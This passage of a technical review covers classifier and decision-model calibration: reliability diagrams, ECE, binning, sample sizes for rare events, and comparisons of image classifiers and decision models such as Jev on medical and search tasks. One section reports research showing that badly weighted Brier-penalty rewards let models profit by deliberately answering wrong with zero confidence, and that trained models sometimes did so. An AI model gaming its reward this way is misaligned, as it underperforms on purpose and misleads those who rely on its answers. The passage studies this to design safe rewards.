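| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward with a Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the ordinary reward raised accuracy slightly on the unfamiliar tasks but made calibration worse. It improved both on HotpotQA, the dataset the model had trained on, so someone who tested only on that kind of question would have concluded that accuracy and calibration rise together.

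Both results may have the same explanation. With the ordinary reward, the ECE equals the error rate in both settings (0.37 and 0.46), as it would if the model claimed nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The base model's figures fit an average confidence of about 93%. If so, training raised confidence by roughly 7 points in both settings. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it hardly changed on the other tasks, so the gap there widened. The lower ECE on HotpotQA thus came from better answers, not from an improved ability to tell which answers were wrong. A correct answer had only a 50% chance of getting a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

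The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. If the model gives confidence q, the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \big(q - \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\big)^2.$$

An obvious worry is that the model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. For an answer with a chance p of being right, it is

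$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when q = p, so the best confidence to report is the true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. In theory, then, the penalty does not reduce accuracy.

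In the experiment, the penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and raised it on the other tasks by 2.3 points. It reduced the ECE to 0.03 on HotpotQA but only to 0.21 on the other tasks, which is still a large error for a controller to act on. Training a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were right gave much of the same benefit without changing the reward. Its confidences had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, but this method requires running two models. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the penalty reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained briefly to imitate written uncertainty analyses had the best calibration but lost a good deal of accuracy on other kinds of task, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew. The theorem describes what the reward favours, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular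 training run will achieve it.

The size of the penalty also matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the theorem to a much wider range of rewards. If the Brier penalty has weight k, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, this is −0.12, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and report a confidence of 0, which earns 0. They prove that weights are safe up to 1 but not above it. More generally, if a reward makes honest confidence optimal, then at near-zero confidence a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. A fixed reward for correctness combined with log loss doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as its reported confidence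 approaches 0. In their experiments, models trained on such flawed rewards sometimes learned to answer selected questions wrongly.

Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalise overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The true probability is still the best report under all of them, but a model that can't report it exactly loses less reward by erring on the side penalised less. The trained models tended to err on that side, so the choice of reward can affect whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

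### Three generations of image classifiers

The 2017 findings suggested that image classifiers would report less trustworthy probabilities as they became more accurate. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 180 models from 16 families. Each family was a set of models with the same basic design in different sizes. The trend had not continued. Some of the most accurate families, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were also among the best calibrated. Neither design uses convolution, the sliding-filter operation on which earlier image networks relied.

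Within most families, though, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Choosing a larger version of the same design may therefore improve accuracy but lose some calibration, even though switching to a newer design may improve both.

More training data consistently made models in a family called BiT more accurate, but it barely changed the ECE of one model in that family. After temperature scaling, which fits the number T to held-out data, that model's ECE was 0.0185 when the first phase of training used 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with a middle-sized dataset and 0.0185 with 300 million images. Training for longer on the same amount of data made models more accurate but worse calibrated.

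Minderer and colleagues also tested the models on distorted and unusual images. On these, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Larger models were also better calibrated, whereas on ordinary images they were worse. They conclude that work on accuracy will probably continue to improve calibration. This is the best evidence for using accuracy as a guide, and it covers far more models than the studies that suggest otherwise.

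In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the relation had reversed again in newer models. They compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer). On ImageNet, the recent designs were more accurate but had higher calibration errors. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. This time the cause was underconfidence, as the recent models were right more often than their probabilities implied. One plausible contributor is label smoothing, a common training technique that sets the target for the correct class somewhat below 1.

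Six models are too few to establish a general law about accuracy and calibration. But the study shows that accuracy can rise by more than four points while calibration error more than doubles, and that the error can have the opposite sign from the one engineers had learned to expect.

Temperature scaling, a simple rescaling of the logits, removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error, reducing its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The Vision Transformer's ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.021. The Vision Transformer was better calibrated before scaling, but ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was better calibrated afterwards.

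The correction was less reliable on unfamiliar images. Hekler and colleagues tested 19 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. All the models became less accurate as the corruption became more severe. The older models were already overconfident, so their calibration errors grew. The recent models' calibration errors shrank because their accuracy fell closer to the probabilities they reported, which had been too low. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary test photographs, where the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 and the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

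Recalibrating a recent model on clean images removes this underconfidence. Temperature scaling improved EVA's calibration on clean images and under mild corruption, but under severe corruption it raised the model's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth. More elaborate correction methods also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. ConvNext remained underconfident even on severely shifted images, so how much a shift reduces underconfidence varies from model to model.

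The ImageNet results also did not hold for medical images. On four medical datasets, ranging from about 800 to more than 110,000 images, the convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the transformers, whether the designs were old or new. An engineer who chose a design for its calibration on ImageNet could easily have ended up with a worse-calibrated one for medical images.

### Models built to return probabilities

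If accuracy and calibration diverge because developers train for only one of them, models trained for both should do better. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that takes some text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe says that its training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, makes higher confidence correspond to higher accuracy. It has not published the training data, the reward or the model's design, as Denney and DiGiuseppe note, so outsiders can only test the results. Other companies, including Liquid AI and OpenAI, soon had similar products, usually called decision models.

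The broadest evaluation, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), tested Jev on 37 public datasets. When Jev had to choose one of several options, its probabilities were good overall, with a median ECE of 0.028 over 22 datasets, but it was overconfident on 20 of them. On single yes/no questions it was slightly underconfident, giving "yes" an average probability of 0.465 when 51.8% of the right answers were "yes". When asked many yes/no questions about the same text, such as whether it expressed each of 28 emotions, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, although only 4.1% of the right answers were "yes". Jev answers each question separately, so it can't account for the fact that a text rarely expresses more than one or two emotions.

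The direction of Jev's error thus depends on the form of the question. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested this with questions whose true probabilities were known. For example, the input might state that event A has a probability of 0.105, or give counts from which to calculate it, and Jev then judged whether A was true. Jev's probability was off by 0.082 on average for yes/no questions. The average error was 0.236 when Jev chose between "True" and "False", mainly because it reported very high probabilities for "True" whenever the true probability was above one half. Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third answer, "uncertain", which the two-way choice leaves out. This fits the data fairly well, though other explanations could too. In a worked example, a reported 0.632 corresponds to a corrected probability of about 0.40. If the two kinds of error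 are equally bad, this correction changes the decision from acting as if the statement is true to acting as if it is false.

Search is a harder test because people have to judge whether a passage answers a query. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared Jev's probabilities with human assessors' judgements. Of the passages that Jev gave a more than 90% chance of being relevant, only 66% were. Jev also gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 query-passage pairs and was wrong on 158 of those. As a result, its log loss was 1.315, much worse than the 0.783 of FLAN-UL2, an older language model, even though Jev ranked relevant passages above irrelevant ones at least as well.

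The same study gives a real example of what the temperature table shows. When the researchers replaced the assessors' detailed question with a simpler two-level one, Jev's Brier score worsened from 0.213 to 0.322, but the chance that it scored a relevant passage above an irrelevant one hardly changed, from 86.1% to 85.5%. They then applied a correction with two fitted numbers, which can't change the order of the passages. The Brier scores became 0.147 for the detailed question and 0.156 for the simpler one, so the wording had mostly changed the scale of the probabilities.

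The probabilities are harder to interpret when more than one option is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a case in which Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions all gave more than 0.90 to one suitable passage and less than 0.10 to another. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so they can't each be the chance that the option is correct. A controller that discards every option below 0.10 would discard a correct passage in this case.

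### Comparing models on the same task

Accuracy carries some information about calibration. Deußer and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.83) between Jev's accuracy and its ECE across the datasets on which it had to choose an option. Where Jev was often wrong, it was usually overconfident too. However, they compared one model's results across many tasks, while someone choosing a classifier has to compare many models on the same task.

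They also gave the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Jev outperformed Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets by each dataset's usual measure, but the average ECE was almost identical, at 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, Jev was more accurate (78.7% against 73.2%) but had a slightly higher ECE (0.129 against 0.124). On a dataset of emotions in short messages, Jev was 1.4 points more accurate but again had a higher ECE (0.279 against 0.249).

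Denney and DiGiuseppe found a larger difference between Jev and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper language models. Luna was right 84.2% of the time when deciding whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation, and Jev was right 76.2% of the time. But when the researchers asked each question once, Luna had the higher calibration error on all eight tasks they compared this way. Luna's probabilities were often extreme. On another task, choosing which of two political parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's.

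Part of this gap came from how the researchers obtained Luna's probabilities. They normally used the model's internal probabilities for the next piece of text. On a task about types of terrorist attack, Luna was better calibrated than Jev when it wrote its probabilities in its reply instead. On a task that compared pairs of survey answers, the gap disappeared when the researchers averaged over both orders of presentation. An approval based on one way of extracting the probabilities may therefore not hold for another.

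Medical questions show how much the result can vary even between the same two models. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model that gave its probabilities in writing. These are the results for two of their tests:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions (MetaMedQA) | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.343 |
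| Exam questions (MetaMedQA) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.316 |
| Difficult diagnoses (DiagnosisArena) | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.570 |
| Difficult diagnoses (DiagnosisArena) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.293 |

The more accurate model was better calibrated on the diagnoses, but it had more than twice the other model's calibration error on the exam questions. Both models were overconfident on average in both tests.

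Suppose a controller accepts any answer to the exam questions with a probability of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a doctor. It would accept 52.9% of Jev's answers, of which 93.4% would be right, and 93.2% of GPT-6 Sol's, of which only 85.9% would be right. It would let through 48 of Jev's errors and 180 of Sol's, even though Sol made fewer errors overall (237 against Jev's 346).

When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared Sol and Jev at similar rates of acceptance, Sol's accepted answers were right at least as often as Jev's, and Sol had the better Brier score, so it would be wrong to conclude that Jev is the better model for this job. Sol's probabilities rank its answers usefully but are on the wrong scale, so a fixed threshold of 0.9 accepts too many. Sol's accuracy was a sign of its greater potential, and its ECE was a sign that using its probabilities without adjustment was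 risky.

In a small study of medical triage, different measures of probability quality favored different models. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and four language models on partial case histories with four possible actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient to urgent care. Jev came fourth of the five by macro-F1, which scores the labels and gives each action equal weight. It had the best Brier score, 0.610, compared with 0.632 for GPT Sol, the model with the best labels. But two of the other models had a better ECE than Jev, and Jev's log loss of 1.371 was slightly worse than the 1.347 from always reporting each action's overall frequency.

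The labels also didn't show how rarely Jev asked for more information when it should have. That was the right action in 37 of the 135 decisions, but Jev chose it in only 3 of them, compared with 10 for GPT Sol. The test covered just 62 patients' cases, so the small differences in Brier score may not hold up in a larger test. The study is more useful for showing that one can't infer how the models rank on one measure from how they rank on another.

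### What a probability of 0.98 can mean

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave 13 decision models the same 1,273 exam questions and looked at the answers to which each model assigned a probability of at least 0.90. Jev had 877 such answers, with an average probability of 0.982, and 98.3% of them were right. Solar Decide had 1,017, with an average probability of 0.979, but only 89.2% were right. If the probabilities had been accurate, Jev would have made about 16 errors and Solar Decide about 21. Jev made 15, close to the expected number, while Solar Decide made 110, about five times as many as expected.

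The models' overall accuracy would not have predicted their error rates at high confidence. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, at 67.7%, but only 6 of the 199 answers it rated at 0.90 or higher were wrong (3%). Solar Decide Flash had the highest error rate at that threshold, with 96 wrong answers out of 752 (12.8%). An automated system that acted only on answers rated 0.90 or higher would have been wrong about four times as often with Solar Decide Flash as with Kev 4B. However, it would have passed far more questions to a human with Kev 4B.

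Jev's excellent result on this exam doesn't carry over to other tasks. The next table combines it with the results of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho:

| Task | Jev's accuracy | Share of answers at 0.9 or higher | Accuracy of those answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 88.3% | 68.9% | 98.3% |
| Modified exam questions (MetaMedQA) | 74.8% | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| Medical abstracts (PubMedQA) | 78.4% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
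| Difficult diagnoses (DiagnosisArena) | 59.8% | 17.3% | 75.9% |

A system that acts without review at 0.9 would be wrong in 2% of those actions on the first task and 24% on the last. Jev's overall accuracy predicts only some of this variation. Jev is more accurate on the medical abstracts than on the modified exam questions, but its confident answers are less reliable on the abstracts. The top row may also overstate performance, because the exam questions are public and the models may have been trained on them.

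An engineer who knows only that a classifier is 90% accurate therefore can't tell how far off its probabilities are, or in which direction. The networks of 2017 were overconfident, ConvNeXt is underconfident, and Jev can be either. The direction determines which mistake the car at the crosswalk makes, and the size of the error affects how often. An overconfident classifier reports a small chance of a pedestrian as even smaller, so the car drives on when it should stop, as it does with A. An underconfident one reports that chance as larger, so the car stops for mailboxes.

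## Testing whether the reported probabilities match what happens

An engineer can measure the size and direction of a classifier's errors directly, by checking how often the event happened at each level of reported probability. For the car at the crosswalk, the steps are:

1. Set aside test cases that played no part in training the classifier, choosing between models or fitting a correction. They should resemble the cases that the car will meet.
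2. Record the probability of a pedestrian exactly as the controller receives it, after any rounding or averaging.
3. Sort the cases into groups with similar probabilities.
4. In each group, compare the average reported probability with the share of objects that were pedestrians.
5. Plot the second number against the first, with the group's size and an error bar.

The resulting plot is called a reliability diagram. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point above the diagonal means that pedestrians are more common in that group than the classifier reports. These are the points for A and B, with 95% confidence intervals as error bars:

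| Classifier | Reported | Observed | 95% interval | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98% | 97.8% | 96.6% to 98.6% | 900 |
| A | 0.1% | 1.32% | 1.1% to 1.6% | 9,100 |
| B | 90% | 90.0% | 88% to 92% | 800 |
| B | 20% | 20.0% | 18% to 22% | 1,350 |
| B | 0.127% | 0.127% | 0.06% to 0.23% | 7,850 |

A's low group is the only one whose interval excludes the reported probability. The whole interval is also above the action threshold of 0.99%, so the car should be stopping for these objects. (B's frequencies match exactly only because the example is invented.)

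The diagram can hide an error or show a false one, depending on how it is drawn. On ordinary axes from 0 to 1, A's low group would be at (0.001, 0.013), which looks like it is on the diagonal. On logarithmic axes, the thirteenfold error is obvious. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns against placing each point at the centre of its group's range, because this can move a perfectly calibrated group off the diagonal by up to half the range's width. For a group that runs from 0 to 0.1, that is 0.05, or five times the car's threshold. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing the point at the group's average reported probability instead.

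### Choosing the groups and the class

Groups usually have either equal widths (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or equal numbers of cases. Equal widths work badly for the crosswalk because every object with a probability below 0.1 goes into one group, whether or not the car would stop for it. Equal-size groups put more of the boundaries where most of the objects are. According to *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024), most of the literature on reliability diagrams favours choosing groups with roughly equal error bars. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found in simulations that equal-size groups gave more accurate estimates of calibration error than equal-width ones (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020). If the controller's threshold is known, it makes sense to add a boundary there so that no group mixes cases that lead to different actions.

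Groups that are too wide can hide errors in opposite directions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* Suppose an event happens in 75% of cases, and a model reports 0.749 whenever it is going to happen and 0.751 whenever it isn't. The model is badly wrong at both values, and its true calibration error is about 0.376. But a group from 0.7 to 0.8 contains all the cases, and its average forecast is within 0.001 of the observed frequency. A controller with a threshold of 0.75 would take the wrong action every time.

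Groups that are too narrow each contain too few cases to give a reliable frequency. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the size of the test set. They propose using as many groups with equal numbers of cases as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each group to the next. In their tests, this rule led to the same choice of correction method as a more careful estimate of the calibration error for seven of ten image classifiers. The standard ECE with 15 equal-width groups did so for three.

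The number of groups can affect the ECE even with plenty of data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, on a large set of exam questions, and switching between 10 and 20 groups changed the result by up to about 13%. The model's stated confidence was nearly always 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many answers into another group.

Testers must also decide which probabilities to check. Most published ECEs cover only the top label, which leaves out the smaller probabilities that the car's decision may depend on. A class-wise test checks each class's probability separately, and the strictest test checks the whole vector at once. The strictest test needs far more data because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues can plot its results for at most four classes, and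 suggest merging classes when there are more. If a car only needs to decide whether to stop for pedestrians, merging all other classes into "not a pedestrian" discards no information needed for that decision.

### A low ECE with a dangerous error

A's top-label probabilities are 0.98 and 0.999, and its labels are right in 97.8% and 98.7% of those cases. Its ECE is therefore

$$0.09 \times |0.978 - 0.98| + 0.91 \times |0.987 - 0.999| \approx 0.011.$$

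A's ECE is 0.011 and B's is zero. A's low group contains 13 times as many pedestrians as its reported probabilities imply, and the car drives past all 120 of them. An ECE of 0.011 would still normally count as very good. It is lower than that of ConvNeXt, the recent image classifier from the previous section, even after temperature scaling (0.016).

The ECE is low because it measures the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. A gap of 0.012 can change a controller's action for nearly every object when the threshold is 0.0099, but only for objects with probabilities very close to 0.5 when the threshold is 0.5.

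Rossellini and colleagues prove that if the costs of a false alarm and a miss are scaled to add up to 1, the ECE is an upper limit on the average cost per case that one could save by adjusting the reported probabilities. At the crosswalk the two costs add up to 101, so an ECE of 0.011 guarantees only that the avoidable cost is at most about 1.1 units per object. Stopping for every object costs 0.9, so the guarantee is useless here, and it gets weaker in proportion as missed pedestrians become more costly.

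The safety-critical class and the groups on either side of the action threshold should therefore be checked first. The main check is whether each group's observed rate falls on the same side of the threshold as its reported probability. All three of B's groups pass, and A's low group fails. If the cost ratio is uncertain, the check should cover the whole range of plausible thresholds. Ratios from 20 to 500 give thresholds from 0.048 down to 0.002.

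The check should also be run separately for each condition, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the results are pooled. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) describes a family of language models that choose between fixed options and reports tests on 307,900 decisions. The smallest model had a pooled ECE of 0.003, but 0.017 on general questions, 0.011 on medical ones, 0.031 on financial ones and 0.040 on legal ones. It was overconfident on the general questions and underconfident on the medical and financial ones, so the errors partly cancelled. The largest model had a pooled ECE of 0.010, but 0.226 on one set of product-catalogue questions. A car's classifier could similarly look well calibrated overall while the probabilities it reports for pedestrians are too low at night and too high by day.

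### How much error to expect by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will almost always have a positive ECE in a test. If 100 objects each have a 0.9 chance of being pedestrians, the number of pedestrians will usually be a little above or below 90, and ECE counts either as an error. In a group of $n_m$ cases with probability p, the average gap due to chance is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

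For 100 cases at 0.9, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.024 between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. A perfectly calibrated model tested on ten such groups would have an ECE of about 0.024, twice A's. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a million tests of a perfectly calibrated model, with 200 cases in each. The usual ECE was consistently large, although the true calibration error was zero.

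The amount of chance error also depends on the model. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a test on a single case drawn from two equally common classes. A model that always gives the correct class a probability of 1 and a model that always reports 0.5 are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a measured error of 0 and the second 0.5. They conclude that comparing two models' ECEs directly isn't justified.

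An evaluator can compare a model's expected calibration error (ECE) with what chance would produce if the model were calibrated. The evaluator draws cases from the test set at random, with replacement, and simulates an outcome for each using the model's reported probability. They then calculate the ECE of the simulated data and repeat the process, for example 1,000 times. If few of the simulated ECEs are as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the model's ECE. The same simulations give the range in which each point in the reliability diagram would be expected to fall if the model were calibrated.

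For A, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.0006. A's actual ECE is about 20 times that, so it clearly fails this test even though its ECE looks small. But failing the test doesn't show that the error matters. Lane notes that with enough data, every real model fails. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues applied the test to networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the networks with the best log loss failed quite consistently. The test is most useful for ruling out chance, and one still has to check whether the error changes the controller's actions.

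A more direct approach is to estimate the probability that a group's true rate is above the threshold. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, argue that safety cases should not rely on single figures such as a 99% detection rate, which tended to overstate performance in their experiments. One of their tools is the beta distribution, which describes the plausible values of a rate after r events and s non-events. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, its parameters are r + 1 and s + 1. With 120 pedestrians among 9,100 objects, there is about a 99.9% chance that the true rate in A's low group is above 0.99%. In a test a tenth of the size, with 12 pedestrians among 910 objects, that chance would be only about seven in eight. The engineer would still know that A's 0.001 was wrong, but would not know whether the car should stop.

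### Sample sizes for rare events

Groups with very low probabilities are the hardest to test because most contain few events or none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no pedestrians in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5% when n reaches about 3,000. An engineer therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no pedestrians to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.1%. If one of the cases is a pedestrian, the engineer needs about 4,700.

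If no events occur, it takes about 3/p cases to show that a group's event rate is below p. That is about 300 cases for the car's threshold of 0.0099 and 10 million for the Starlink satellites' threshold of 3 in 10 million. Checking the probability itself takes more cases than checking whether it is above or below the threshold. B's low group has 7,850 objects, and its interval still runs from about half the reported probability to nearly double.

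These numbers refer to cases within the group. A test set of 10,000 objects may have only 50 with a reported probability between 0.005 and 0.01, just below the threshold. Even if none of the 50 is a pedestrian, the true rate could still be 5%. It may be worth collecting more cases in this range, as long as one selects them by their reported probability and not by whether they turned out to be pedestrians.

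The cases must also be independent. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 mailboxes provide much less evidence than 3,000 different objects. Many of the 96,922 general decisions in Yan and Guo's tests came from shared source records. When they allowed for this, the standard error of the models' accuracy was 4.2 to 4.6 times as large as if the decisions had been independent, so the tests provided only as much evidence as roughly 5,000 independent decisions.

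### Measures without groups

Researchers have proposed many alternatives because the choice of groups affects the answer, and Lane's review covers 82 calibration measures. Every measure faces the difficulty that a classifier may report a slightly different probability for each case, so that each value occurs only once. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a form of the proof that no method can estimate the true calibration error accurately for every possible model, however large the test set. Each method has to assume that the error doesn't change sharply between nearby probabilities.

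A measure called rankECE sorts the cases by reported probability. For each case, it subtracts the reported probability from the outcome (1 or 0) and multiplies this difference by the same difference for the next case. It then averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the signs of neighbouring differences match only by chance, and the products average out to zero. If the reported probabilities are too low in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to be positive together, which raises the average. This average estimates the mean squared gap between reported probabilities and actual frequencies, and on average it doesn't overstate that gap.

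*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the unsquared calibration error by fitting a correction to one part of the test data and evaluating it on the rest. For each remaining case, the correction indicates whether the reported probability is too low or too high. The gap between the outcome and the reported probability counts as positive if it is in the indicated direction and negative if it isn't. The average of these gaps is correct if the correction always has the right direction, and too low otherwise. The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which a single ECE does not.

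Berta and colleagues compared the methods using the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most methods that fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of tests, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. Still, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-size groups was about as accurate as the standard version of V-ECE on these two-class problems. V-ECE had a clear advantage only with three or more classes. For a car that distinguishes pedestrians from everything else, well-chosen groups are probably good enough, and they also show where the error is.

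Rossellini and colleagues designed a measure for controllers with thresholds, called Cutoff Calibration Error. For every possible interval of reported probabilities, it sums the differences between the outcome and the reported probability for each case in the interval, then divides by the total number of cases. The score is the largest absolute value over all intervals. Unlike the true ECE, it can be estimated reliably from data. For A the score is also about 0.011, so the number alone is no more cause for concern. But the interval that produces it contains the low group and excludes the high one, which shows the engineer where to look.

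### Counting the members of each class

Ullah and colleagues object that the Brier score, ECE and log loss each give one figure for all classes, while a car needs good probabilities for pedestrians in particular. They propose a simple check. Adding up the probabilities that the classifier gives to a class across the test set yields the number of members it expects, and the error is the difference from the actual number:

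$$\text{error}_c = \Big|\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{jc} - n_c\Big|,$$

where $p_{jc}$ is the probability of class c for case j and $n_c$ is the true count. They repeat the calculation on random subsets of the test data and report the mean and variance of the error for each class.

The check detects the error in A's probabilities, which sum to 900 × 0.98 + 9,100 × 0.001 ≈ 891 pedestrians, although there are 1,000. B's probabilities sum to 1,000.

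Ullah and colleagues tried the check on the two CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, a simple convolutional network and a ResNet, which is a deeper design. They also trained both designs on MNIST:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Brier score (0 to 2) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Simple | 98.1% | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 98.7% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple | 77.0% | 0.373 | 0.048 |
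| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 86.5% | 0.205 | 0.046 |

In both tests, the more accurate network also had the better overall Brier score and ECE, so choosing by accuracy would have been right on these measures.

For some individual classes, the simple network had the lower mean error and variance in its class counts. This was true for the digit 5, where the two networks were almost equally accurate (882 and 883 correct out of 892). It was also true for the cats in CIFAR-10 (class 3), even though the simple network recognised only 649 of 1,000 and the ResNet recognised 835.

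Ullah and colleagues take this as evidence that a less accurate network can have better probabilities for a particular class. That can happen, but their measure is weak evidence for it. It is a calibration test with all the cases in one group, so cat probability wrongly given to photographs of dogs can make up for probability missing from photographs of cats. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 photographs of each of its ten classes, so if a model gave every photograph a 0.1 chance of being a cat, the probabilities would add up to exactly 1,000. The model's counts would also be almost right on random subsets, even though it couldn't tell cats from trucks. A small count error is therefore little evidence that a controller can rely on the individual probabilities, though a large one is a useful warning.

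### Calibration and the ranking of errors

When a human can review only a fixed share of the cases, what matters most is how well the classifier ranks them, as in the remote operator example. ECE doesn't measure this, as Yan and Guo's three decision-only models illustrate:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy after deferring the least confident 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 83.1% | 0.003 | 92.5% |
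| 2 billion | 84.1% | 0.006 | 93.2% |
| 4 billion | 86.0% | 0.010 | 94.7% |

The largest model had the highest ECE, but it was the best for deferral. Part of its advantage was that it made fewer errors. To separate this from how well each model ranked its predictions, Yan and Guo compared each model's ranking with an ideal one that put all of that model's errors last. The largest model came closest to its ideal, so it also ranked its predictions better than the other models did.

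This result shows that small differences in ECE are a poor reason to prefer one model for deferral. It doesn't show that a badly calibrated model would be safe to use, because all three ECEs are low. If the system instead defers every answer below a fixed probability, calibration does matter, as it did for GPT-6 Sol's exam answers.

### When people disagree about the labels

All these tests compare probabilities with recorded outcomes, and for images the recorded outcome is usually someone's judgement. When several people label the same image, dataset builders commonly keep only the majority's answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that discarding the other answers can make a model seem better calibrated than it is.

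In one experiment, researchers constructed a dataset of three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label was always the first class. The researchers then used temperature scaling to fit a network's probabilities to the majority labels. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels fell from 0.033 to 0.011. Against the labels of randomly chosen annotators, it rose from 0.063 to 0.096, because the scaling had made the network more confident about points on which people disagreed.

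The effect also appears in real data. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On these photographs, two networks corrected with majority labels still had ECEs of 0.043 and 0.045 against individual annotators' labels. The ECEs were higher, at 0.106 and 0.116, in a language task where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Tao and colleagues picked one annotator's label at random for each case, calculated the ECE, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions.

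Whether annotators' disagreement is the right standard depends on the task. If the question is how people would interpret a sentence, the share who give each answer is a reasonable target. But an object beside a crosswalk either is a pedestrian or isn't. Ullah and colleagues suggest using the share of annotators who call a blurry image a pedestrian as its probability, but people may all misjudge dark or distant figures in the same way. If 10% of annotators see a pedestrian in a certain kind of image, the share of such images that actually show one could be 2% or 40%. A later, closer view of the same object often settles what it was, so it provides a better label for the car's test.

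## Pricing the errors at the controller's thresholds

A reliability diagram can show that the objects A scores at 0.001 are pedestrians 1.3% of the time, but it doesn't put a price on that error. The Brier score and log loss look like natural ways to do so, because both depend on the probabilities as well as the labels. In the crosswalk example, however, they agree with accuracy:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
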